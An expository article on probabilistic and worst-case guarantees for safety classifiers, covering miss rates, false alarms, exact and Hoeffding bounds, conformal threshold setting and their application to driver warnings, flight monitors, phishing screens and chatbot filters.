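# Probabilistic and worst-case guarantees for classifiers that flag unsafe conditions

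## What a safety classifier does and how it can fail

A safety classifier is a model, trained on examples, that takes in a description of a situation and either flags it as unsafe or lets it pass. The description may be a camera image, the state of a robot or a message typed to a chatbot. Engineers use safety classifiers as alarms where nobody can write a rule that separates dangerous situations from harmless ones. Nobody can read the learned rule either, and a model that did well on its examples may still let through a dangerous case that differs from them. Researchers try to limit that risk with two different kinds of guarantee. One uses statistics on labelled cases to bound the probability that the classifier lets an unsafe case pass. The other proves, by analysing the classifier's calculations, that no small change to a particular input can alter its output.

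### Three alarms

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a warning system for drivers. A forecasting model predicts how the surrounding traffic will move, and the system warns the driver if the predicted distance to the closest car is too short. A situation counts as unsafe if the true distance would have fallen below a fixed limit without a warning. The system has only the forecast when it decides whether to warn, so its errors come from the difference between the predicted and true distances.

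Timing is harder for the flight-test monitor that Feldman, Harp and colleagues built and tested in simulation in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025). Test pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres when engineers only partly know how the aircraft handles, so the pilots need a signal to break off before something goes wrong. In the manoeuvre studied, the pilot applies rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second, and the flight becomes unsafe once the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. The monitor uses the last three readings to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, then checks whether that state is closer to those from unsafe simulated flights or safe ones. The alert has to come a quarter of a second before the limit is reached, so one that comes only a tenth of a second before counts as no alert.

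The third alarm is a filter on a chatbot. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter Anthropic developed to stop users from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It examines each exchange between user and model and refuses those it classifies as harmful. "Unsafe" here is a judgement about text and doesn't correspond to a physical quantity such as distance or acceleration. Unlike the weather or a rudder, some users also want the filter to fail.

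### Misses and false alarms

A safety classifier gives each case a danger score, which estimates how dangerous the case is, and flags every case whose score reaches a threshold. (Luo and Feldman and their colleagues score safety instead, so low scores mean danger, but the two conventions are equivalent.) A miss is an unsafe case that the classifier does not flag, and the miss rate is the probability of a miss among unsafe cases. The false alarm rate is the probability that the classifier flags a safe case. Most of the literature calls a miss a false negative, but *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2024) treats "safe" as the positive answer, so its false positives are misses.

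Suppose a classifier gives eight cases the following scores.

| Danger score | In truth | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | unsafe | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| 0.71 | unsafe | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| 0.62 | safe | false alarm | false alarm | passes |
| 0.55 | unsafe | flagged | flagged | miss |
| 0.40 | safe | false alarm | passes | passes |
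| 0.34 | unsafe | flagged | miss | miss |
| 0.18 | safe | passes | passes | passes |
| 0.05 | safe | passes | passes | passes |
| **Misses** | | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| **False alarms** | | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Lowering the threshold removes misses but adds false alarms. This happens because the scores of safe and unsafe cases overlap. The safe case at 0.62 scores higher than two of the unsafe ones, so no threshold can classify all three correctly. Luo and colleagues point out that if safe and unsafe cases had the same distribution of scores, no threshold could tell them apart, and if the distributions did not overlap at all, a single threshold could separate them without error. Real classifiers fall between these extremes, and only a better score reduces both misses and false alarms.

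A classifier with a threshold of zero flags everything, so its miss rate is zero but it is useless as an alarm. A buyer therefore learns very little from a bound on the miss rate alone. Luo and colleagues showed this with a system that warns when a robot arm is about to fail to pick up an object. With a target miss rate of 5%, the system missed 5% of failures and raised false alarms on 11% of good grasps. With a target of 10%, false alarms fell to 4%. When they replaced the system's score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its bound but the false alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%, because a score that carries no information can meet a 5% target only by flagging about 95% of all grasps.

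In practice, reducing false alarms can sharply increase misses. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) screened emails for phishing with scores from a language model. A stricter threshold cut the false alarm rate from 4.0% to 0.8% but doubled the share of phishing emails missed, from 6.2% to 12.5%. Whether the stricter threshold is better depends on how common phishing is. Among 10,000 emails of which 200 are phishing, it would produce about 310 fewer false alarms and 13 more misses.

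Where to set the threshold depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are, and builders differ on which to limit first. Luo and colleagues fix the miss rate first, because a needless warning may only annoy while a missing one can be catastrophic. Cunningham and colleagues started with refusals. While developing their filter, they set thresholds so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial run, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. To look for misses, they relied on more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system with its owner's consent. Red-teaming shows which attacks worked but does not give a miss rate. The choice of threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. In an earlier version of the system, a first classifier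 that used little compute sent about 10% of traffic to a more accurate second one. The first classifier's threshold could be that low because its false alarms used some extra compute but did not cause refusals.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) also study chatbot filters, and in *Beyond Red-Teaming* they compare two rules for choosing the threshold. The first picks the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is 1 minus the miss rate minus the false alarm rate. The second uses the lowest score of any harmful example in the evaluation set, which guarantees no misses on that set. In the table above, Youden's J is one half at all three thresholds because it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which they are not for most alarms. The second rule would put the threshold at 0.34. This gives two false alarms out of four and does not guarantee catching the next unsafe case, which may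 score 0.33.

### Where the cases come from

The operating distribution is the mix of cases that the classifier encounters in use, with their frequencies. For the driver warning, it covers roads, weather and the habits of other drivers. Feldman and colleagues had to construct theirs by drawing the aircraft's unknown properties at random from a plausible range and simulating a flight for each draw. A miss rate depends on the operating distribution, so the same classifier can have one miss rate in Boston and another in Singapore, the two cities where one of Luo and colleagues' driving datasets was recorded.

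Estimating a miss rate from test cases requires an assumption about how those cases relate to the ones met in use. The usual assumption is that all cases are drawn independently from the same distribution, so no case carries information about another. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption, which requires only that the order of the cases carries no information, so a new case is equally likely to have appeared anywhere among the old ones. Names drawn from a hat without replacement are exchangeable but not independent, since each draw changes what is left. The difference matters for driving data because moments from the same journey resemble each other. Luo and colleagues observe that each such moment can still be exchangeable with test moments taken from other journeys. Their guarantee then holds for each moment considered alone, but the failures may cluster. That may be enough for a driver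 who will face at most one dangerous moment, but a company with a large fleet has more reason to worry about warnings that fail together.

An adversary is someone who chooses or alters inputs to make the classifier fail. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) separates the parts of an environment that behave much the same whatever the system does, such as the weather, from those that respond to it, such as a person trying to break its safety measures. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls modifying an input to attack a finished model an evasion attack. The modified input, called an adversarial example, is similar to the original but produces a different output. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker may only be able to send it inputs and observe the outputs.

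The perturbation set is the set of changes to an input that a worst-case analysis allows. For images, it commonly includes every change that moves each pixel by at most r. These changes look small, but there are too many to test one by one. If a picture has 10,000 pixels and each can stay the same or become one or two brightness steps lighter or darker, there are 5 to the power 10,000 possible pictures, a number about 7,000 digits long. This is why researchers are interested in proofs. The idea is hard to apply to text because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Kezins and colleagues regard finding a workable, meaningful perturbation set for text as an open problem.

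### The two guarantees

Write α for the target miss rate, x for an input and v for a change to it.

| | Probabilistic guarantee | Worst-case guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Pr(not flagged, given unsafe) ≤ α | For this x and every v of size at most r, the output on x + v equals the output on x |
| Ranges over | unsafe cases drawn from the operating distribution | all changes to one case |
| Exceptions | up to a fraction α | none |
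| Rests on | labelled cases that match those in use | a proof about the classifier's computation |

With α at 5%, the probabilistic guarantee allows five in a hundred unsafe situations to pass without a warning, and those five could all occur on rainy nights. Luo and colleagues list as future work a driver warning whose 95% guarantee holds both in rain and in dry weather. The probabilistic guarantee does not limit false alarms, and it applies only to the mix of cases it was derived for.

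The worst-case guarantee covers every change in the perturbation set, but only for one input. A certificate for one photograph does not apply to the next, or to changes outside the set, such as fog or a tilted camera if the set holds only small pixel changes. It also does not establish that the original output was right. If the classifier fails to flag an unsafe input x, a certificate proves that it will also fail to flag every altered copy in the set. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, counts an altered input as adversarial if its label differs from the one the model gave to x, whereas *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) compares that label with the true one. By Zhao's definition, a classifier that never flags anything is perfectly robust even though it misses every unsafe case, so this guarantee, like the other, can be met trivially.

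Neither guarantee implies the other. A classifier may miss only one unsafe case in a thousand even though, for almost every case it catches, some tiny change would make it miss, provided such changes rarely arise by chance. A classifier may also keep the same output under every small change to a thousand stored images and still fail in conditions those images don't show, such as snow.

### Calibrated probabilities

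A third kind of assurance, calibration, is easily confused with the first. A classifier's scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that one in ten of the cases scored 10% turns out unsafe. The standard measure is the expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting predictions into bins by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and actual accuracy across the bins. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) applies this measure to chatbot filters. Mao and colleagues go further and bound the difference between predicted and true chance for groups of situations with similar predictions. They predict from images the chance that a simulated racing car will still be on the track some steps later. Their bound holds in at least 95% of cases and averaged 0.022.

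Even perfect calibration does not limit the miss rate. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier scores 900 cases at 10% and 100 cases at 90%. Then 90 cases in each group are unsafe. A threshold of 50% flags only the second group, so it misses half of the 180 unsafe cases. A badly calibrated classifier, on the other hand, can make no errors. If it scores every safe case 0.1% and every unsafe case 0.2%, a threshold between those scores separates them perfectly. Improving the calibration may not change any decisions. In their phishing test, Bista and colleagues had only 10 or 11 distinct scores, and two standard methods of recalibrating probabilities gave the same results in practice as a threshold on the raw scores.

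### Where the defenders part

He and colleagues argue that nobody can prove a complex system safe in every scenario. They say the aim should be to prove that its residual risk, the probability of harm that remains when the whole system is in use, is below a set threshold. Kezins and colleagues want proofs that cover whole regions of inputs, because red-teaming shows only that the attacks people tried have failed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) takes an intermediate position, calling for robustness to most changes rather than all. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) similarly describes a spectrum from the average case to the worst case. Zhao recommends worst-case analysis for security and probabilities for benign settings, but adds that safety is a property of the whole system, so claims about the model alone are misleading.

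They differ on four questions. The first is whether the test cases represent the cases met in use, since otherwise the measured miss rate does not describe performance in use. The second is how much of a guarantee remains when an opponent chooses the inputs. The third is whether anyone can show a very small miss probability, given that the threshold He and colleagues cite for aircraft is one failure in a billion flight hours. The fourth is whether a classifier that meets its bound also limits the harm, since a warning helps only if somebody acts on it in time.

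## The case for bounding the miss rate by testing

Aircraft makers design to a maximum failure rate, and He et al. want a similar limit for robots, self-driving cars and other machines that run on learned models. For a safety classifier, calculating such a limit takes little more than basic arithmetic.

### Proof or rate

Let s be a scenario, such as one drive across a city, and let f(s) be 1 if the system fails in it and 0 if it does not. He and colleagues define residual risk as the average of f(s) over the scenarios the system will meet:

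Residual risk = E[f(s)], with s drawn from P(s; φ, π)

Here φ stands for the system's behaviour and π for the behaviour of its surroundings. Since f is either 0 or 1, its average is the probability of failure. The paper compares three ways of arguing that a system is safe.

| Approach | Claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical evaluation | The average of f(s) over simulated scenarios is low | The simulator differs from the world, so the real risk may be higher |
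| Provable deterministic safety | f(s) = 0 for every scenario | Too much computation, or too much caution |
| Provable probabilistic safety | E[f(s)] < θ, for a threshold θ set in advance | Someone must bound every source of error |

The main argument against the deterministic approach is that it scales poorly. The number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables needed to describe the surroundings, and the time to verify a neural network can grow exponentially with its size. Analysts can simplify the problem to save computation, but they then have to allow for whatever they left out, which may make the system too cautious to use. He and colleagues add that after decades of work nobody can show that a self-driving car will never crash on real roads. This is a strong argument about whole systems in open surroundings, but it does not rule out a worst-case guarantee for something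 narrower, such as one image.

They also argue that a proven rate is enough to justify deployment, because people already accept some rate of failure. Besides the aircraft threshold of 10^-9 per flight hour, they cite thresholds of 5 × 10^-7 "per population" for crashes of self-driving cars and 10^-4 per item for robots that handle objects. The car figure is weaker evidence of what society tolerates than the aircraft figure, because it is the level that half of survey respondents would accept, while the aircraft figure comes from certification rules.

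These thresholds apply to whole systems, while a miss rate is the share of unsafe cases that a classifier fails to flag. A bound on the miss rate supplies one factor in the residual risk, which also depends on how often unsafe cases arise. For example, if a driver meets a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours and the warning system misses 1% of such situations, the driver will face a danger without a warning about once in 100,000 hours.

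### A test without a miss

A classifier with miss rate p catches n independent unsafe cases in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If its miss rate is 1%, it will catch all 300 cases in a 300-case test about 4.9% of the time. If its miss rate is 2%, that falls to about 0.2%. So a perfect score on 300 cases is good evidence that the miss rate is not much above 1%.

To turn this into a bound, choose δ, the chance of error one is willing to accept, and find the miss rate at which a perfect score would have exactly that probability. Solving (1 − p)^n = δ gives

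p = 1 − δ^(1/n)

With δ at 5% and n at 300, the bound is 0.99%. At 95% confidence, the rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the equation becomes np = 3. He and colleagues give an equivalent result for whole systems. If N independent trials all end safely, the failure rate is below ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

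The same formula gives the number of cases to collect. Bounding the miss rate at 1% with 95% confidence requires 299 unsafe cases without a miss, since 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99^n is below 0.05. Only unsafe cases count, so if one email in 50 is phishing, a tester has to go through about 15,000 emails to find 299 phishing ones.

The number 299 does not depend on the classifier, whether it is a rule with five parameters or a neural network with billions, and the tester does not need to know how the classifier works. This is the main advantage of testing over proof, which takes more computation as the model grows. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, describes the test as a game in which a learner has to convince a verifier. The learner commits to a classifier, the verifier draws fresh examples, and the bound follows from the number of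 errors. A regulator could play the verifier without trusting anything the manufacturer says about training.

The 95% describes the procedure. If many testers each drew their own cases and calculated a bound, at least 95% of them would get a bound at or above the true miss rate. The guarantee applies to the particular classifier under test, but nobody can tell whether a given test produced a bound that was too low.

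A classifier is likely to pass the test only if its true miss rate is well below the bound. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% would get through 299 cases without a miss only 22% of the time. One with a rate of 0.1% would still fail about one time in four.

### A test with some misses

Most tests turn up a few misses, and the same reasoning then gives the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. For example, a classifier might miss 3 of 300 cases in a test. If its true miss rate were 2%, it would have three or fewer misses about 15% of the time, so 2% remains plausible. If the rate were 3%, that would happen only 2% of the time, which is below the 5% limit, so the test rules out 3%. The bound is the largest miss rate that the test doesn't rule out, here about 2.6%.

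In general, with k misses in n cases, the bound is the largest miss rate p for which the probability of k or fewer misses is at least δ. Statistical software computes it as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. This reduces to the formula above when k = 0.

Whatever the true miss rate is, the bound falls below it only when the test produces so few misses that the probability of getting that many or fewer was under δ. Together, all such results also have a probability under δ, which proves the guarantee. Langford calls the bound essentially perfectly tight because, for a classifier with a large enough error rate, it fails in almost exactly a fraction δ of tests.

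The table compares it with two alternatives, for 300 unsafe cases at 95% confidence.

| Misses in 300 | Observed miss rate | Clopper–Pearson | Bell-curve shortcut | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 0% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 1.9% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% | 5.0% | 10.4% |

The bell-curve shortcut estimates the spread of the results from the data and treats them as normally distributed. In this table it is always too optimistic, and when there are no misses it puts the miss rate at exactly zero. Langford found the same fault when he trained decision trees on a collection of standard datasets. Some of the intervals extended below 0 or above 1, and those for trees with no test errors had no width. He attributes the habit to a time when exact bounds were hard to compute, and recommends reporting the exact bound instead. The shortcut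 is least reliable at low error rates, which are what the builder of an alarm is trying to achieve.

### Why Hoeffding's inequality needs more cases

Hoeffding's inequality is a standard tool in machine-learning theory. It gives a bound that anyone can write down without software:

p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

If a test finds no misses, bounding the miss rate at 1% with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 unsafe cases using Hoeffding's inequality, 50 times as many as the exact method. Both bounds are valid, but Hoeffding's is much looser when misses are rare.

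The difference comes from the variance. A yes-or-no result with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.01 when p is 1%. Results therefore scatter much less when the miss rate is low. Hoeffding's formula gives the same margin however many misses there are, so the margin has to be wide enough for a miss rate of one half, where results scatter most.

The derivation in Langford shows how Hoeffding's inequality loses information. The exact probability of no misses in n cases is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), and Hoeffding's inequality replaces this with the larger quantity e^(−2np²). At a miss rate of 1%, p is 0.01 and 2p² is 0.0002, so Hoeffding's inequality requires about 50 times as many cases. This ratio increases as the target miss rate falls, because the number of cases grows with 1/p under the exact method and with 1/p² under Hoeffding's. A bound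 of 0.1% takes 2,995 cases by the exact method and about 1.5 million by Hoeffding's.

For a poor classifier, it hardly matters whether the interval is Hoeffding-type or exact. Langford's example is a weather forecast that is wrong on 38 days out of 100. At 90% confidence, the Hoeffding-type interval for its error rate runs from 26% to 50%, and the exact one from 30% to 47%. But a builder who uses Hoeffding's inequality to estimate the cost of testing a good alarm may wrongly conclude that the testing is unaffordable.

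### What the test assumes

The bound assumes nothing about the classifier, but it does assume that the unsafe test cases are independent draws from the operating distribution. Langford calls independence the one assumption in his model that nobody can verify, and he advises judging it separately for each application. In his weather example, it roughly holds for days that are far apart. It holds less well for driving data. Suppose 300 dangerous moments come from 30 journeys, ten from each, and the classifier catches either all or none of the moments in each journey. The test then contains only 30 independent results, and a perfect score gives a bound of 9.5% instead of 1%.

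The labels must also be correct, since the test measures only how often the classifier disagrees with them. The measured miss rate excludes unsafe cases that labellers marked as safe, and the classifier may well miss the same cases that people do. If labellers overlook 2% of unsafe cases and the classifier misses all of those, the true miss rate could be nearly 3% even with a bound of 1% on the rest.

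The tester also has to fix the number of cases in advance. A 1% bound takes 299 cases with no misses or 473 with one, so a tester who gets one miss in the first 299 may be tempted to add another 174 and pass the classifier if those contain no misses. Under that policy, a classifier with a true miss rate of 1% passes 7.6% of the time, although either test with a fixed number of cases would pass it no more than 5% of the time.

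Finally, the developers must finish the classifier, including its threshold, before they see how it does on the test cases. Until then, they may train it any way they like.

### Using the same cases twice

Suppose 20 versions of a classifier each have a true miss rate of 1%, and a team tests them all on the same 299 unsafe cases. Each version has a 5% chance of catching every case. If the versions' misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one catches every case is about 64%. A team that plans to deploy such a version and report a miss rate below 1% "with 95% confidence" will therefore probably make a false claim.

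The Bonferroni correction fixes this by dividing δ among the candidates. With 20 versions and δ at 5%, the team calculates each bound with an allowed failure probability of 0.25%. The probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so it stays within 5% however the versions' misses are related. The team can then choose any version whose bound is low enough. The correction requires only modestly more cases, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Establishing a 1% bound takes 597 cases with no misses for 20 versions, and 986 for 1,000. Picking a threshold by looking at the test cases is also a choice among candidates and needs its own protection.

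Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, applied the correction to chatbot filters. Their filter is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to block or allow each input. Only the wording of the instructions can be varied, because the filter has no danger score and therefore no threshold to adjust. They generated 20 candidate wordings from training data, calculated a Clopper–Pearson bound for each on separate attacks, and discarded those whose bound exceeded the target. From the rest, they chose the one that let through the most harmless inputs.

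One of their tests used attacks hidden in otherwise harmless text. With a target of 10%, the chosen filter missed 6% of attacks on fresh data and let through 84% of harmless inputs. Instructions from a standard optimiser with no limit on misses let through 90% of harmless inputs but missed 33% of attacks. Across two language models, two sets of attacks and three targets, the method found an acceptable candidate in eight of twelve settings and returned nothing in the other four. In all eight, the miss rate on fresh data stayed within the target. The targets were loose, at 10% to 30%. With 20 candidates and their δ of 10%, accepting a candidate at a 10% target takes 51 attacks without a miss, while a 1% target would take 528.

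Bonferroni's correction works when the team lists its candidates before the test, but not when a developer reads the missed cases and rewrites the classifier to catch them. In the extreme, a classifier could memorise the 299 test cases, score perfectly and miss every other unsafe case.

Jawad and colleagues also tried a method that allows some feedback without invalidating the bound. It first calculates a bound for each new wording on the training data and rejects the wording if the bound is above the target. Otherwise, it compares the bound with the result on the protected test attacks. If the training bound is the more conservative of the two, the developer learns only that the check succeeded. If not, the developer gets a rounded estimate, and the method counts the disclosure against a limited budget. The search has to stop when the budget runs out. This version found an acceptable filter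 in all twelve settings, but sometimes the filter blocked many harmless inputs. With the 10% target on the hidden attacks, it missed 2% of attacks but let through 58% of harmless inputs, compared with 84% for the simpler method.

### How much "provable" means

An obvious objection is that He and colleagues call a guarantee provable although it depends on a model of the world. Most of their tests would take place in a simulator, and someone has to decide how simulated pedestrians behave and how often it rains.

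Their answer is to put the modelling errors into the inequality. They prove that the residual risk is below θ if

simulated failure rate + sampling error + system error + environment error < θ

The sampling error is the gap between the failure rate in the simulated sample and the rate an endless simulation would give. The system error is the change in failure probability when the real machine replaces the simulated one, and the environment error is the change when real surroundings replace simulated ones. If the surroundings change later, engineers would update the simulator with new data, which according to the paper should be necessary only occasionally. After a software update, they would have to verify the system again. According to the paper, no effective solution for such updates is yet known to be in practical use.

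He and colleagues contrast this with quantitative risk assessment, in which experts list the events that could start an accident and estimate their probabilities. Experts can reach different answers. A simulator built from recorded behaviour leaves less to personal judgement, and others can check its failure rate.

The inequality is correct, but it proves a limit on the real failure rate only if someone can bound the system and environment errors, which is the hardest part. Together, these errors are at least as large as the gap between the real and simulated failure rates. To prove a rate below one in a million, engineers would have to show that this gap is smaller than one in a million, which may be nearly as hard as measuring the real rate directly. The paper proposes ways to estimate the errors, including road tests and statistical comparisons of real and simulated scenarios, but acknowledges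 that both are difficult to calculate.

The paper also suggests reducing the amount of testing by proving safety for a region of ordinary scenarios and testing only outside it. If the proof covers 99% of the scenarios the system meets, then 299 tests without a failure, drawn from the remaining 1%, bound the overall failure rate at 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. Engineers would still need good evidence that the proof covers 99% of scenarios.

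The miss rate is easier to bound for a classifier that reads stored images or messages. Testers can run the actual classifier on real unsafe cases, which removes the system error. If those cases come from the operating distribution, this also removes the environment error, leaving only the sampling error, which the Clopper–Pearson bound controls. The flight-test monitor's builders had to simulate the unsafe flights, so they could not remove the errors this way.

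## Setting the alarm threshold so that the miss rate is guaranteed

The tests described so far require the classifier, including its threshold, to be fixed before testing. A builder with only a few dozen unsafe cases would rather use them to choose the threshold and still have a guarantee. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, makes this possible by using a new case's rank among old ones.

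### Ranking a new case among old ones

Suppose the calibration set contains 19 unsafe cases that were not used in training, and the builder sets the threshold at the lowest of their danger scores. If these cases and a new unsafe case are exchangeable, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the lowest score. The classifier misses the new case only if its score is the lowest, so the probability of a miss is one in 20, or 5%.

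With n unsafe cases and the threshold at the kth lowest of their scores, the probability of missing a new unsafe case is k/(n + 1). Ties can only reduce this probability, because the classifier also flags a case that scores exactly at the threshold. This holds for any classifier and any distribution of scores. If the scores separate safe and unsafe cases poorly, the lowest unsafe scores will be very low, so the threshold will be low too and the classifier will raise many false alarms.

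Luo and colleagues apply the ranking to unsafe cases only, a variant called Mondrian conformal prediction. Their algorithm lines up the new case with the n unsafe calibration cases, from most to least dangerous, and warns if its position is no higher than (1 − α)(n + 1). A new unsafe case is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions. The number of positions that bring no warning is α(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number, so it is less than α(n + 1) + 1. Dividing by n + 1 gives their bound:

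Pr(miss) ≤ α + 1/(n + 1)

With 50 unsafe cases and α at 5%, α(n + 1) is 2.55, so three of the 51 positions produce no warning. The miss rate is 5.9%, which is within the bound of 7.0% but above 5%. To guarantee 5%, Luo and colleagues first reduce α by 1/(n + 1), here to about 3%. Two positions then produce no warning, and the miss rate is 3.9%. This puts the threshold at the second-lowest score.

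The calculation does not use safe cases. A builder can therefore deliberately collect far more dangerous situations than a driver would meet, as long as they resemble the ones met in use. Luo and colleagues checked this by deleting safe examples from their calibration data, and the results stayed much the same.

### How few cases are enough

A small calibration set makes the guarantee expensive. Luo and colleagues prove that if a rule uses only the order of the scores, and keeps the miss rate within α whatever their distribution, then

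false alarm rate ≥ 1 − (n + 1)α

With nine unsafe cases and a 5% target miss rate, a rule that uses only the rank of a new case's score among those nine will set off the alarm for at least half of all safe cases. A new unsafe case has a 10% chance of landing in each of the ten possible positions, so a rule that lets cases pass in even one position misses at least 10% of unsafe cases, twice the target. The rule can get down to 5% only by setting off the alarm half the time regardless of the score, and this flags safe cases too. Luo and colleagues conjecture that rules using the scores themselves have the same limit, but they did not prove it.

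The limit reaches zero at 1/α − 1 unsafe cases, which is 19 for a 5% target. False alarms still occur at that point because the scores of safe and unsafe cases overlap. Luo and colleagues found that a modest surplus, about 30 unsafe cases for a 5% target, was enough for good results.

### Driver warnings and failed grasps

The driver warning experiment used 952 scenes of 20 seconds each from nuScenes and about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds each from a Lyft dataset. An off-the-shelf model called Trajectron++ forecast the traffic. The score was the predicted distance to other cars, adjusted so that a car in the line of travel counted as closer than one to the side. Only one trajectory was taken from each scene, because trajectories from the same scene resemble each other. This left 50 to 70 unsafe calibration cases in nuScenes and about 50 in the Lyft data.

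They repeated the calibration on 100 random splits of the data and averaged the results. They set a target miss rate of 5% on nuScenes and varied the target from 2% to 10% on the Lyft data. On both datasets, the average miss rate stayed within the theoretical bound and came within one or two percentage points of the target. The false alarm rate on nuScenes was well below 1%.

The grasping task was harder. A neural network estimated the probability that a robot gripper would pick up a synthetic object, and the alarm used that probability as its score. With a target miss rate of 5%, it raised false alarms on 11% of good grasps. Luo and colleagues then made random noise a quarter of the score, and later half. False alarms rose each time, but misses stayed within the bound.

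### What the average conceals

All these miss rates, including the 5% in the 19-case example, are averages over both which unsafe cases end up in the calibration set and which one comes next. A manufacturer calibrates once and then sells the result, so its customers get the miss rate for that one calibration set, which may be higher or lower than the average.

Suppose the scores are continuous and the threshold is set at the lowest of 19 scores from unsafe cases. Let t be the danger score below which 5% of all unsafe cases fall. The deployed alarm misses more than 5% of unsafe cases if the threshold is above t, which happens when all 19 cases score above t. The probability of this is 0.95^19, or 38%. By the same calculation, the alarm misses more than 10% of unsafe cases in 14% of calibrations. The average miss rate is still 5% because the rate is below 5% in the other 62% of calibrations.

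An average guarantee limits the miss rate averaged over all the calibration sets one might have drawn, while a high-confidence guarantee limits the miss rate of the deployed alarm and fails for at most a fraction δ of those sets. If the threshold is set at the lowest score among the unsafe calibration cases, 59 such cases are enough to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% with δ = 5%, because 0.95^59 is about 4.8%.

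More cases don't fix the problem if the builder keeps using the average rule, because that rule raises the threshold as the cases accumulate.

| Unsafe cases | Threshold at | Average miss rate | Chance that the deployed miss rate exceeds 5% | Standard deviation of the deployed miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | lowest score | 5% | 38% | 4.8 points |
| 199 | 10th lowest | 5% | 46% | 1.5 points |
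| 1,999 | 100th lowest | 5% | 49% | 0.5 points |

As the number of cases grows, the chance of exceeding the target miss rate approaches one half, but the excess shrinks. With 1,999 cases, few people would care that the miss rate was 5.4% instead of 5%, but with 19 it could easily be 10%. These figures come from the beta distribution. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* that the miss rate follows this distribution when the scores are continuous and independent.

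In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) object to conformal alarms mainly because the guarantee limits the average miss rate across calibration datasets, so a single alarm can still miss more often than the target. In a simulated toy problem with a 5% target, they calibrated many alarms on different data. The average miss rate was below 5%, as promised, but many of the individual alarms exceeded it. They argue that a designer with one dataset gets one alarm and cannot tell whether its miss rate is above the target.

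Luo and colleagues reply that their average guarantee always holds, while a high-confidence guarantee holds only with probability 1 − δ. That is correct, but a bad calibration is possible under either guarantee. The average guarantee includes that possibility in the 5%, where good calibrations offset bad ones, and the high-confidence guarantee states it separately as δ. Farid and colleagues have the better argument for an alarm that a company calibrates once and installs in thousands of cars, because every car then has the same calibration, and if it is bad, there are no good ones to offset it.

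### The price of confidence

Luo and colleagues also argue that their method needs fewer unsafe cases, a number proportional to 1/α rather than the 1/α² that standard learning theory requires. If so, anyone with few unsafe cases and a strict target would be unable to get the confidence that standard learning theory provides.

Their calculation bounds the miss rate of a fixed threshold with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires ln(1/δ)/(2α²) unsafe cases even if none are missed. The exact binomial calculation in the previous section showed that the inequality is not the tightest possible bound, even up to constants, when misses are rare, although they describe it that way. The table gives the smallest number of unsafe cases with which each method can meet a target, using 95% confidence for the last two columns.

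| Target miss rate | Average guarantee | High confidence, exact | High confidence, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 150 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 600 |
| 2% | 49 | 149 | 3,745 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 14,979 |

At 95% confidence, the exact high-confidence guarantee requires about three times as many cases as the average one, whatever the target miss rate α. The factor is roughly ln(1/δ), so it rises to 4.6 at 99% confidence. The 1/α² scaling in the number of cases comes from Hoeffding's inequality, not from the confidence requirement.

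Luo and colleagues give the example of an alarm that catches all of 30 dangerous situations. They are right that this doesn't establish a miss rate of at most 5% with high confidence, since an alarm with a 5% miss rate would catch all 30 about 21% of the time. But catching another 29 without a miss would establish it with 95% confidence, so several hundred more cases aren't needed.

The exact column has the same numbers as a test of a finished classifier without a miss, even though here the builder used the cases to choose the threshold. This choice needs no correction, unlike the choice among 20 unrelated classifiers, because thresholds are ordered. The chosen threshold is too high only if it lies above t, a fixed number that doesn't depend on the calibration set. So only one event has to be unlikely, that too few calibration cases score below t.

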